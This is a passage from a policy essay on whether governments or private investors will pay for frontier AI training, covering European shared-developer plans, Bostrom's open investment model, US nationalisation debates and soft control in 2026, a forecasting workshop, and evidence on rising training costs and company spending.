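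High costs therefore lead to public funding only within a range, which in this example is $40 billion to $100 billion. The range moves as models improve. If the next model costs ten times as much but customers will also pay ten times as much for it, private investors can still fund it. So a forecast of rising costs doesn't show that costs will soon reach this range unless it includes a forecast of revenue. Heim made a similar point when he told Meyer that a model would have to be "quite good" to justify spending 1% of GDP on training it.

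The third step relies on the idea of a public good, something that many people can use at once and that nobody can easily be stopped from using. A published model is partly like this, because one person's copy takes nothing from anyone else's. But running a large model takes expensive chips and electricity, so *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) calls AI models "impure" public goods. It compares them to a library so large that visitors can't find a book without hiring a guide, so in practice only people who can pay for a guide can use the free books.

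Its other comparison is with a lighthouse that charges fees to shipowners. Fees can sometimes cover the cost of a public good, if someone finds a way to collect them. The argument for government funding is therefore stronger for the benefits of AI that are hard to charge for.

Safety is probably the best case, because a better method of controlling AI would protect people who aren't customers of the company that invented it, and the company couldn't charge them for it. Customers do pay for some kinds of safety. A bank wants a model that doesn't make mistakes with its accounts, and Abecassis and colleagues see reliable AI as an unmet need that mid-sized countries with strong AI research are well placed to meet. But the bank has less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, points out that how a company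 makes money could raise or lower its customers' demand for safety and security.

Basic science is another benefit that is hard to sell. Stanford HAI (2024) estimates that Google spent less than $1,000 building its first transformer in 2017 and almost $200 million on computing for its best Gemini model in 2023. Universities can't afford to train such models, so fewer scientists outside the companies can study how they work. National security, by contrast, has a natural customer in the government, which can pay a company for what it needs, as it does with fighter aircraft, without funding everything else the company builds.

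A weakness in the fourth step is that a government can often buy the missing benefit separately. It could give universities computing time or pay for safety research on existing models, for far less than a new frontier model would cost. If investors would build the model anyway, public money for training it would add little. The argument for funding a whole model is strongest when the benefit depends on owning one, which matters most to countries that have none.

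### Particle accelerators and space telescopes

Supporters of public AI projects often compare them with big scientific instruments. Baldi calls for an AI "telescope", the largest computing centre on Earth, where scientists could build and study the most powerful models. Hundreds of permanent staff would work with thousands of university laboratories, much as physicists do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

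He estimates that the James Webb Space Telescope will cost about $10 billion over its lifetime, and CERN's Large Hadron Collider a similar amount. His AI centre would cost more than $100 billion, and perhaps $1 trillion if governments ran it for 10 or 20 years. He compares this with the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which together cost the United States more. A rich country can therefore find the money, but governments usually spend such sums on emergencies rather than research.

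The instruments also differ from AI in ways that affect who should pay. No company would build a collider, because nobody can sell a discovery about the early universe. Companies already build frontier models, and Baldi accepts that his centre would compete with them directly. A collider can produce new results for decades, while AI chips fall behind within a few years, so an AI centre would have to replace its main equipment every few years to keep up.

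### Why the threshold is lower outside the United States

The threshold depends on how much money a country's investors have and how much they are willing to risk. American venture capitalists put about 30 times as much into AI in 2025 as Chinese ones did, so a project that is easy to fund privately in the United States might need state funding in China. Even in the United States, a government project is possible for reasons other than cost. Participants at a workshop described in IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* estimated the chances that a US government-led project would build and acquire a certain kind of advanced AI. They gave a 14% chance that this would happen through a government-led consortium, 9% through a single private contractor and 4% through a government laboratory.

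Middle powers, countries other than the United States and China with enough money and talent to matter in AI, would need government funding at much lower project costs. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argues that their capital markets are too shallow to fund a frontier project, even if they combined all their venture capital, so governments would have to provide most of the money. No single middle power's government could afford the project either.

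Abecassis and colleagues explain that sharing the cost would help small countries because training a model costs the same whether ten million people use it or 300 million. Running a model costs a small country less because it has fewer users. They project that the most expensive training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion, though they warn that such figures are unreliable. That is about $19 for each American and more than $600 for each Swede. If the whole European Union shared it, the cost would be about $15 a person.

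The largest European companies could probably pay for one such run. It would be harder to keep paying, year after year, for the experiments, failed attempts and new computers that follow. Abecassis and colleagues think no middle power could sustain this alone without something like a wartime economy. Leicht notes that existing companies such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada have not come close to the frontier. Lack of money may not be the only reason, because Meta has plenty and has also struggled to keep up. Still, most middle powers have probably passed the threshold for a continuing frontier programme, even if not for a single model.

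They could buy access to American models or use free Chinese ones instead, at far lower cost, but paying more would give them independence. By Leicht's account, the US government used export controls in 2026 to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, because of domestic cybersecurity worries. Users in allied countries lost access too, although the decision had nothing to do with them. A company can't easily charge a whole country for protection against that risk, so independence is a better reason for public funding than the general usefulness of AI.

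### Three plans for a shared developer

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* turns this idea into a plan with a budget. Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, propose a wider partnership, and Leicht proposes a much more expensive one.

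| | Centre for Future Generations | Abecassis and colleagues | Leicht |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | €35 billion over three years | No total, but tens of billions for infrastructure | About $500 billion over four years |
| Members | The EU, open to like-minded countries | Countries outside the United States and China with strong AI research | The EU, Canada and Australia, with invitations to Britain, Japan and South Korea |
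| Method | Several lines of research into trustworthy AI | Pool existing computers and talent, and look for new approaches | Copy the American companies at similar scale |
| Control | Decisive leaders with democratic oversight | Member states oversee leaders who run daily operations | Founders run it like a private company, and each country appoints a senior "czar" to deal with them |
| Private money | Yes, after screening | Possible, through industry partners | Welcome, but not to be relied on |

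The project proposed by the Centre for Future Generations would have one main site for researchers and up to five for computers. Its budget would be about a third the size of the budget for Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme, but that is small by the standards of AI companies in 2026. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster. That is $15 billion a year, slightly more than the entire European project would spend annually.

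Abecassis and colleagues would share costs and rights in proportion to the money, computers, data or people each member contributed. They don't try to match American spending, but they hope to attract researchers who dislike working for secretive companies. They calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But many of those researchers already have well-paid jobs in American laboratories, and a link to another country doesn't mean they would move there.

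Leicht's figure is by far the highest because he tries to count everything:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented computers and public supercomputers, to start early | $25 billion |
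| Electricity and improvements to the grid | $13 billion |
| Access to other companies' AI agents | $3 billion |

These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht says he is no expert on chips and could be wrong by a lot, and some of his smaller figures are inconsistent. For example, he allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers over four years, but the salaries he gives come to less than $5 billion. Such errors hardly change the total, which depends mostly on the chips. The chips and data centres alone would cost $69–75 billion a year, several times the Centre for Future Generations' annual budget.

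The governments would own the resulting company and could later sell part of it, much as European states did with the aircraft maker Airbus. A government that pulled out early would lose its investment, which gives it a reason to stay. The plan also depends on buying American chips for a project that the US government might want to stop. Leicht proposes that the members respond by threatening to withhold things that American companies need, such as the Dutch machines that make advanced chips. He admits this is very risky, since the members would be using their best bargaining power on one project.

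The plans also show that reasons for public funding can conflict. Scientists want open access to models, while a security project has to keep secrets. Leicht would take public supercomputers away from the scientists who use them now, which would weaken the research that Baldi wants governments to support.

Europe's actual commitments are closer to the smaller plans. As of November 2025, according to Abecassis and colleagues, the EU had committed more than €20 billion to AI computing. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer was running with 24,000 chips, and a French machine, Alice Recoque, was due in 2026. The EU also planned five "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. If all five are built, they will together have about a sixth as many chips as Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. Leicht complained in 2026 that the Commission had weakened both the gigafactories and a separate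 plan for frontier AI.

### What happens if nobody wants to pay

The main objection is that governments may also refuse to pay for a project that has become too expensive for companies, and the project may end. High cost ended one big science project in 1993, when the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas. Its estimated cost had risen from about $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, and the government had already spent about $2 billion on it. CERN, which is funded by a group of countries, later built a cheaper accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, with American help and in a tunnel it already had.

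Leicht expects governments to refuse, concluding that "in the real world, none of this will happen". He argues that the sum is affordable, because Germany alone has taken on special debts of a similar size and governments spent hundreds of billions protecting their economies from Covid. But voters could see the damage from Covid, while the danger of depending on American AI is still mostly a forecast.

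Baldi answers that the money would not be wasted even if the project failed, because it would pay for hardware, jobs and training, and others could reuse much of what the project built. This answer is weak because almost any public spending creates jobs, and a large part of this spending would go to chips that lose their value quickly. Much of the money would also go to Nvidia, an American company.

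Abecassis and colleagues make a better argument, that the investment "is not all-or-nothing", because members would still gain data, skilled researchers and computers that their companies and public services could use. If AI progress stalled, members would have spent a modest amount on useful infrastructure, and if it continued, they would already have started. But Abecassis and colleagues also accept that only models near the frontier would free members from depending on others, so these gains alone would not achieve the project's main purpose.

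Leicht thinks a cheaper version would be the worst choice, because a country with a second-rate model would still depend on Washington if it restricted the best models, and could have bought something better for less if it didn't. This argument is persuasive for the most advanced uses, but too strict for others. A country that lost access to American models overnight would be much better off with its own model, even one a year behind, than with none, especially if its hospitals and tax offices had come to rely on AI. A government could reasonably pay for that insurance without trying to reach the frontier, at far less than $500 billion.

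## The view that private money will pay and governments will take control without paying

The United States may never reach the funding threshold that most middle powers have probably passed. Private companies and their investors have paid for American frontier models so far, and some people expect this to continue. They also expect the government to gain a large say over AI through contracts, rules and its power to delay a release, none of which requires it to fund a model. If they are right, rising costs will not determine who controls frontier AI.

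### Why investors might keep paying

A company that has raised all it can from wealthy private investors can still sell shares to the public. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) observes that several leading developers had not yet done so because private investors had given them enough money. Few such investors can supply hundreds of billions of dollars, but a stock market listing also brings in pension funds, index funds and small savers. Complying with the rules for listed companies might cost a very large company $100 million a year, which is trivial next to its computing bill. Founders worry more about revealing secrets to competitors and losing control than about this cost.

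Customers are also paying more. Anthropic's annualised revenue was close to $47 billion in May 2026, 47 times as much as in early 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was heading for its first profitable quarter. The money may not last, because investors can lose confidence quickly. But a developer that struggles to raise money from one kind of investor has not necessarily reached the funding threshold.

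### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom wants to build on private funding rather than replace it. In his model, one or more companies develop AGI, people worldwide can buy their shares, and the host government regulates the companies but promises not to confiscate them. He thinks the situation in 2025 was already roughly like this, so the model can be used to argue against nationalising the companies.

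Bostrom's main example is an American company that he calls AGI Corp. Foreigners, including governments that compete with the United States, could buy its shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The company would spread its data centres across several countries. The US government could still ban unsafe products or stop development until the company met safety standards, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. He doesn't decide whether there should be one such company or several.

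He prefers this to a state project for three main reasons. Courts and investors already understand property rights, while a new institution would be untested. Rich and powerful people in many countries would own shares and so have a reason to oppose seizure. This arrangement could also start immediately, without a treaty or a large public budget.

Bostrom also thinks private ownership would be fairer, because an American state project would exclude from ownership the 95.8% of the world's population who are not American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans would score about 0.96, only slightly worse than the 0.90–0.92 he estimates for share ownership worldwide. An AI company could score worse than that estimate, because its founders,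 employees and early backers can own far more of it than ordinary savers do.

Owning shares may not bring much control either. Bostrom suggests giving an ordinary share one vote and a founder's share 1,000. Suppose the public held a billion ordinary shares and the founders held ten million of theirs. The founders would own about 1% of the company but cast about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but founders would have to agree to that.

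The most difficult part of the model is the government's promise, because a government that can stop a company from selling its best product can destroy much of the company's value without taking its shares. Bostrom discusses some unusual protections, including digital keys that would let a large enough group of countries shut down the company's data centres if the US government broke its promise. An American president who thought AI was vital to national security would be very unlikely to accept that.

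Bostrom thinks foreign shareholders in his model might make rival countries a little less eager to build their own AGI, but not enough to end the race. He also expects the government and the company to work together more closely as AI develops faster, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow. Officials might work inside the company or sit on an oversight board. His model could therefore lead to extensive state control over a company that private investors still fund.

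### Three reasons for a government to step in

A government may intervene because nobody else will pay, because it fears what the technology could do, or because it wants the public to share the profits. Only the first reason calls for public funding. A government that fears the technology needs the power to inspect or stop a model, which does not require owning anything. One that wants the public to share the profits can tax them or take non-voting stock.

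The American debate of 2026 was mostly about fear and profits. In August, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made a rare argument about the companies' need for money in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in Schneier on Security. But they oppose continuing the race at public expense, and would have the companies make AI more useful instead of pursuing AGI, share their research, and train new models only when the public benefit justified the cost. A government that followed their advice would probably spend less on frontier models than investors do now.

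Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, giving the government a stake in their profits. The government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a free-market think tank that opposes the bill. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reported in June that President Trump had also hinted at support for public stakes in AI companies, while David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned against nationalisation.

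Neither proposal began because a company had run out of money. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares so that citizens could benefit from AI, according to *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026). Fortune objected that a stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year would be "a bailout in a blazer". The objection is fair if the government buys new shares for cash, because the company can then spend the money. If the company gives up the shares as a tax or a gift, it receives nothing, and the government gains a claim on any future profits.

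The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel supports the same conclusion. The government took 9.9% of the company in August 2025 for $8.9 billion. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) reports a complaint from the Biden administration's chip programme that Intel had no trouble raising private money. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* puts the stake's value at about $41 billion by late October 2026, after reaching $61 billion. That gain makes similar deals more attractive to politicians, whether or not the companies involved need the money.

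### The argument over public ownership

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026), a journalist who covers national security, argues mainly from fear. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and says that oligarchs should not control it while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at risk. AI companies' leaders have helped him make this case by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which raises the question of why a private company should own it.

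But a government can own a weapon that the public has little control over. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice-President Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president. A secret AI project could be harder to oversee, because AI might also do much of the work of the officials and soldiers who could otherwise refuse an order.

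Some people on the left doubt that publicly owned shares in AI companies would help. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* shares Sanders's worry about the power of a few billionaires but rejects his fund as the answer. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that companies designed AI to make labour cheaper, and that changing the owner would not change this. A government that owned half of a company would also profit when the company's products replaced workers, so it could be slower to protect those workers.

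Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes public ownership in any form. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that many companies should try different ideas because nobody knows in advance which will work. He thinks a government that owned even a small stake in an AI company would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support. He would rather deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

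His argument is strongest against using shares to raise money. A tax would give the public a share of the profits without making the government a part-owner of companies it regulates. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares such a government to a referee with a stake in one of the teams. DeHaven's worry seems reasonable, because some people already see the stakes as a way to gain control. The Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, saying that stakes in AI's suppliers could be "an important point of leverage" for a president who wanted to regulate the industry.

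Thierer is less persuasive about dangerous models. Very few companies can afford to build one, so there is less of the open experimentation he wants to protect. General rules can also take years to write, while a model that is good at hacking can do harm as soon as it is released. And a government that refused to own shares could still stop a company from releasing its best model, as the US government did in 2026.

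Kalash proposes a compromise in which a separate public fund would hold a small stake with few or no votes, and the company would get no protection from competitors, lawsuits or bankruptcy in return. He warns that companies might welcome this arrangement because giving up 5% of their shares could be cheaper than facing strict regulation. His safeguards would help, but a future government could remove them.

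Large government stakes could also frighten away the investors who now pay for frontier AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan would make George Orwell*, describes the original bargain, in which private investors took the risk and private companies owned the results. If investors see a 20% chance that the government will take half their shares without paying, those shares are worth 10% less to them, so they will pay less for new ones. If that fear grew, a policy meant to share the profits could drive away private money that the government would then have to replace.

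### A ladder of control

Soft nationalisation is growing state control over a private company through contracts, rules, security demands or partial stakes, without full ownership. More drastic measures are not always more expensive.

| Step | What the government gains | What it pays | American example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Use of a model and influence over how it works | The price of the service | Claude in classified systems |
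| Security rules | Knowledge of what developers build and how they protect it | The cost of inspections | The June 2026 order and the September accord, both voluntary |
| Release approval | The power to delay or restrict a model | Very little | The restriction on Fable 5 |
| Guarantees | Conditions attached to a loan | Nothing unless the borrower fails | An idea that OpenAI raised and dropped |
| Stakes | Part of the profits, and sometimes votes | The price of the shares, or nothing | Intel, and a proposal for OpenAI |
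| Seizure | Full control | Compensation to the owners | None for a frontier developer |

A contract can give a government more influence over an AI lab than an ordinary customer would have. By early 2026 Anthropic had put its Claude models into classified government systems, but did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, objected to these limits. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the underlying dispute was over who decides which military uses are acceptable. An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can only go elsewhere, but the Defense Department is part of the government that regulates Anthropic. Some cooperation continued, and there were reports in June that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's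 Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

That month Trump also signed an executive order on frontier models. It did not require companies to get a licence, but asked them to let the government test new models for up to 30 days before release. This was formally voluntary, but according to The Cairo Review, several AI executives came to believe that the government expected early access and regular consultation. The White House accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, was also voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relied largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety.

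The government went furthest with Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of Mythos 5. In June it restricted access to the model because it believed someone had found a way around the safeguards. Leicht describes a shutdown at home and abroad, but the Cairo Review describes a temporary restriction on access. Anthropic said the problem was limited, and the government did not publish its evidence. Amazon's cloud business reportedly gave officials the first warning. Companies and agencies seem to have improvised the procedure, so the case is a poor guide to future ones. But it shows that Washington could restrict a leading model without owning any of the company or paying for the training.

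Government stakes in companies became much more common in 2026, but mostly in other industries. In early June, Fortune (2026) cited a Cato estimate that the government had stakes in 20 companies. By late November Cato's figure was 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Mint counted 43 deals, at least 39 of them in chips, raw materials or quantum computing. Earlier governments usually bought stakes during a war or a financial crisis, with Congress's approval. DeHaven told CBS News that the Trump administration had acted without that approval.

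CBS News also reported that the White House was instrumental in bringing back Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia in November, when Trump was still only considering a stake in the company. The steps on the ladder therefore don't measure influence exactly. A president who can help decide who runs the most important chip company has more power over AI than a fund with a non-voting 5% stake in OpenAI would.

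Seizure remains unlikely without a crisis. It would raise hard questions about compensation, patents and the constitution, and many employees might leave. The Cairo Review suggests four events that could make it more likely:

- a model with clearly dangerous abilities;
- a major advance that the government learns about too late;
- armed forces that depend heavily on private models;
- a Chinese breakthrough.

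Mythos was an early example of a dangerous ability, but the government responded with testing and restrictions. It will probably try those again before it tries ownership.

Beijing has even less need to seize a company, since it already influences developers as an investor, customer and regulator. A takeover could drive away the researchers and entrepreneurs who make the companies useful. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would take tougher measures if an important laboratory resisted its guidance or war threatened over Taiwan, but that even these would probably begin with stricter licences and direct instructions.

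### A forecast of a government-led project

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published the results of a three-hour online workshop on whether the US government would lead the development of advanced AI. The participants were six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy, some of whom had worked for the Defense Department, the CIA or AI companies. They made their own estimates, saw each other's reasons, looked at historical cases and talked, then estimated again.

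The question was about the first AI system that makes research on AI methods ten times as fast. In principle, one could test the speedup by giving some research teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then asking judges to compare the results without knowing which team produced them. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop training and acquired the finished model. Participants had to assume that such a system would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035.

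Their average central estimate was 34%, with the experts higher (40%) than the forecasters (28%). They divided the total among five forms:

| Form of project | Chance | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The government coordinates several laboratories | 14% | Rival companies may work together badly |
| One company accepts a government contract | 9% | The government may not want to pick a winner |
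| A government laboratory builds the system | 4% | These laboratories are far behind the companies |
| The government takes over a company's project midway | 4% | Voters and lobbyists would probably object |
| The government legally compels one company to build it | 3% | Companies are already trying to build it |

Even the most likely form of government involvement might not need much public money. One participant noted that most forms would require Congress to approve huge spending, but that a group of companies might need only coordination. Another doubted that the government would spend enough to compete with the companies. Several thought national security was a strong reason for the government to act.

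The historical cases better support the idea that high costs lead governments to get involved. IAPS examined 35 American innovations in five overlapping groups. The government led 78% of the megaprojects, which cost more than 0.1% of US GDP in a year, but only 23% of the important AI developments. Today 0.1% of GDP is roughly $30 billion, and OpenAI raised about four times that in a single round in 2026. AI development is already as expensive as many projects that governments used to lead, but private investors are still paying for it.

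The participants were very uncertain, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. Some disagreed sharply, and discussion hardly changed their minds. The group had only eleven people, and there is little evidence about how accurate this method is over many years. The 34% is better read as a reason not to be confident in either direction than as a precise estimate.

Some of the participants' assumptions look weaker after 2026. They thought the political climate was hostile to nationalisation, but since then a senator has proposed public ownership of half the leading companies and a Republican president has bought shares in dozens of others. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. Participants also worried that the government might not notice an important advance in time, but it noticed Mythos at once. Slashdot's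 *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Sam Altman as saying that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", although he told the same audience that nationalisation didn't seem very likely on the current path.

Other changes make a government-led project less likely. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI was getting closer to improving itself, so there may be little time to set up a public project before a company gets there. The government has also found that it can test and restrict models without running the companies. Under the workshop's definition, neither early access to a private model nor the power to stop its training is enough alone to make a project government-led. The other 66% therefore includes futures with a great deal of government control. Events since the workshop have more clearly raised the chance of strong government influence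 than of a government-led project. Elections could change this again. AP reports that Democrats will control Congress from 2027 and want to regulate AI, but expect resistance from Trump.

### Whether public help already counts as paying

AI companies already receive public help, which weakens the claim that private money pays for frontier AI. Kim points out in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that AI has relied on publicly funded research, electricity networks and tax breaks. The AI Now Institute criticises companies for seeking ambitious, unconditional public support for their infrastructure.

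In July 2025, for example, the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where private companies could build AI data centres and power plants. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order that November, is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use AI to speed up research. It gives AI companies a customer and a partner, but it isn't meant to fund their next frontier model.

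Loan guarantees are closer to direct funding. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could back the company's borrowing. She quickly withdrew the idea, and Altman said the company did not want guarantees for its data centres. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build a data centre, and a government guarantee lowers its interest rate from 8% to 5%. The company saves $300 million a year, and no payment appears in the government's budget at first. But if there is a 10% chance that the company fails and lenders recover only half their money, the guarantee's expected cost to the government is $500 million.

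How much government help matters depends on what investors would have done without it. If they would have built the data centre anyway, cheap land mostly affects where it goes and how soon it opens. Land is also a small part of the cost, since most of Leicht's budget for a frontier project goes on chips and the buildings that hold them. But if nobody would lend to the company without a government guarantee, the company has already reached the funding threshold, even though the money still comes from private lenders.

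So far, the American help looks more like a subsidy for projects that investors already want to build. That would change if investors lost confidence and officials thought the leading developers were too important to fail. Kalash wants any public support to rule out an automatic rescue, but governments find such promises hard to keep in a crisis. The United States government had not planned to own a carmaker, but it became the majority owner of General Motors in 2009 because the company was collapsing.

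## How far training costs would have to grow

Whether the United States reaches the funding threshold depends on how fast training costs grow compared with private funding. Both have grown quickly. The published figures are incomplete, but they are good enough to estimate roughly when costs might overtake private funding and which assumptions affect that date most.

### The historical baseline

Researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford produced the most detailed study of what past models cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. It counted a model as frontier if, at release, it was among the ten that had used the most computation. Epoch's summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier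 AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), covers 45 of these models, and a revised version of the paper covers 41.

Developers rarely publish their costs, so the researchers estimated them from the hardware. For each model, they found or estimated which chips the developer used, how many, and for how long. They then looked up the chips' prices and added the cost of servers and networking. Hardware is still useful after a training run, so they counted only the value it lost during the run, plus electricity. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, because newer chips do more for the same money.

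Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips. Each chip cost $30,000, including its share of the servers and networking, and was released a year before the run. By the start of training, each is worth about $21,700, and it loses about $1,700 during the run. Training therefore costs about $35 million before electricity, but the developer needed $600 million to buy the hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimate a similar gap for OpenAI's GPT-4, with $40 million for the final run and $800 million for the hardware.

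The study also estimated costs by a simpler method, multiplying the hours of chip use by the price of renting chips from a cloud company. This gave costs about twice as high on average, and the difference was much larger for some models. Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million by the first method, while Stanford, using rental prices, estimated that it cost almost $200 million. But the two methods gave nearly the same growth rate (2.4 and 2.5), so the study is a better guide to how fast costs rise than to what any one model cost.

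The final training run accounts for only part of a model's development cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They assumed that experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments raised the total computation to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Staff pay, including equity, made up 29–49% of the development cost, and electricity only 2–6%.

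If the trend continued, the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train, and growth of 2.4 times a year for 3.8 years would bring that to $1.1 billion. But the data stop at the end of 2023 and leave out data centre buildings and the cost of acquiring training data. The costs of individual models also lie far above or below the trend.

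### What is known since 2023

There seems to be no public estimate of how much computation went into the closed frontier models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the trend has held. The best new evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. That evidence is about the company rather than a model.

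Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates, using its own calculation, that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, up from $1.20 billion. Half-year figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited.

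That is nearly five times as much in a year, twice the pace of Epoch's trend. But the two figures measure different things. Anthropic was expanding quickly and working on several models at once, so its research spending could have grown without any single run becoming more expensive.

The filing gives a rough ceiling on the cost of a final training run. If one model had used the whole $5.93 billion, and development took 1.2 to 4 times the computation of the final run, that run would have cost $1.5 billion to $4.9 billion. Anthropic released more than one major model in those six months, so a typical run probably cost less. Epoch's figure of about $1 billion for the start of 2027 still looks reasonable, though perhaps a little low.

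### What private companies can spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta do most of the building. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up their forecasts and gets $720–740 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. He thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Only part of this spending pays for training frontier models.

The four companies' spending has caught up with their income. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on the Turkish site hisse.net, compares their investment with the cash their businesses brought in. Quarterly results like these are normally unaudited.

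| First nine months | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $401.7 billion | $498.0 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $257.4 billion | $496.7 billion |
| Left over | $144.3 billion | $1.3 billion |

Investment grew 93% in a year, while income grew 24%. A company can invest more than it earns only by using savings, borrowing or selling shares. Alphabet and Meta have already stopped buying back shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Investors have noticed the rise in investment, and the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their results that autumn, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

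The specialist developers have less money, but their income is growing faster. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 140% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, when revenue was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Still, the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and in November it sold most of the shares in an $81.3 billion offering, with its co-founders selling the rest. *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* (Asianet Newsable) reports that investors ordered nearly seven times the shares available, even though technology shares were falling that week.

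In November 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion and had computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times its revenue at the time, so the plan depended on income OpenAI did not yet have. Altman's figures are unaudited and now a year old, and OpenAI doesn't publish full accounts to check them against.

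### Borrowing from lenders and suppliers

Anthropic has made a similar bet. Estimates of what it has promised to spend on computing range from $417 billion to $807 billion, because journalists count different contracts and the company blacked out the total in its filing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion, of which Anthropic must pay about $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67 billion.

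Dario Amodei said in a podcast early in 2026 that companies have to order computing capacity years ahead, so a company that expects its revenue to grow tenfold in a year could go bankrupt if revenue grew only fivefold.

Suppliers reduce this risk for lenders by guaranteeing the debt. In one deal, a company set up for the purpose borrowed about $35 billion, bought chips that Google had designed, and leased them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt, according to capefearadvisors in the newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In October 2026 Broadcom announced another deal worth $63 billion. Lenders who wouldn't trust a young AI company with such sums can rely on Broadcom's guarantee. OpenAI's finance chief had suggested that the government provide this kind of guarantee.

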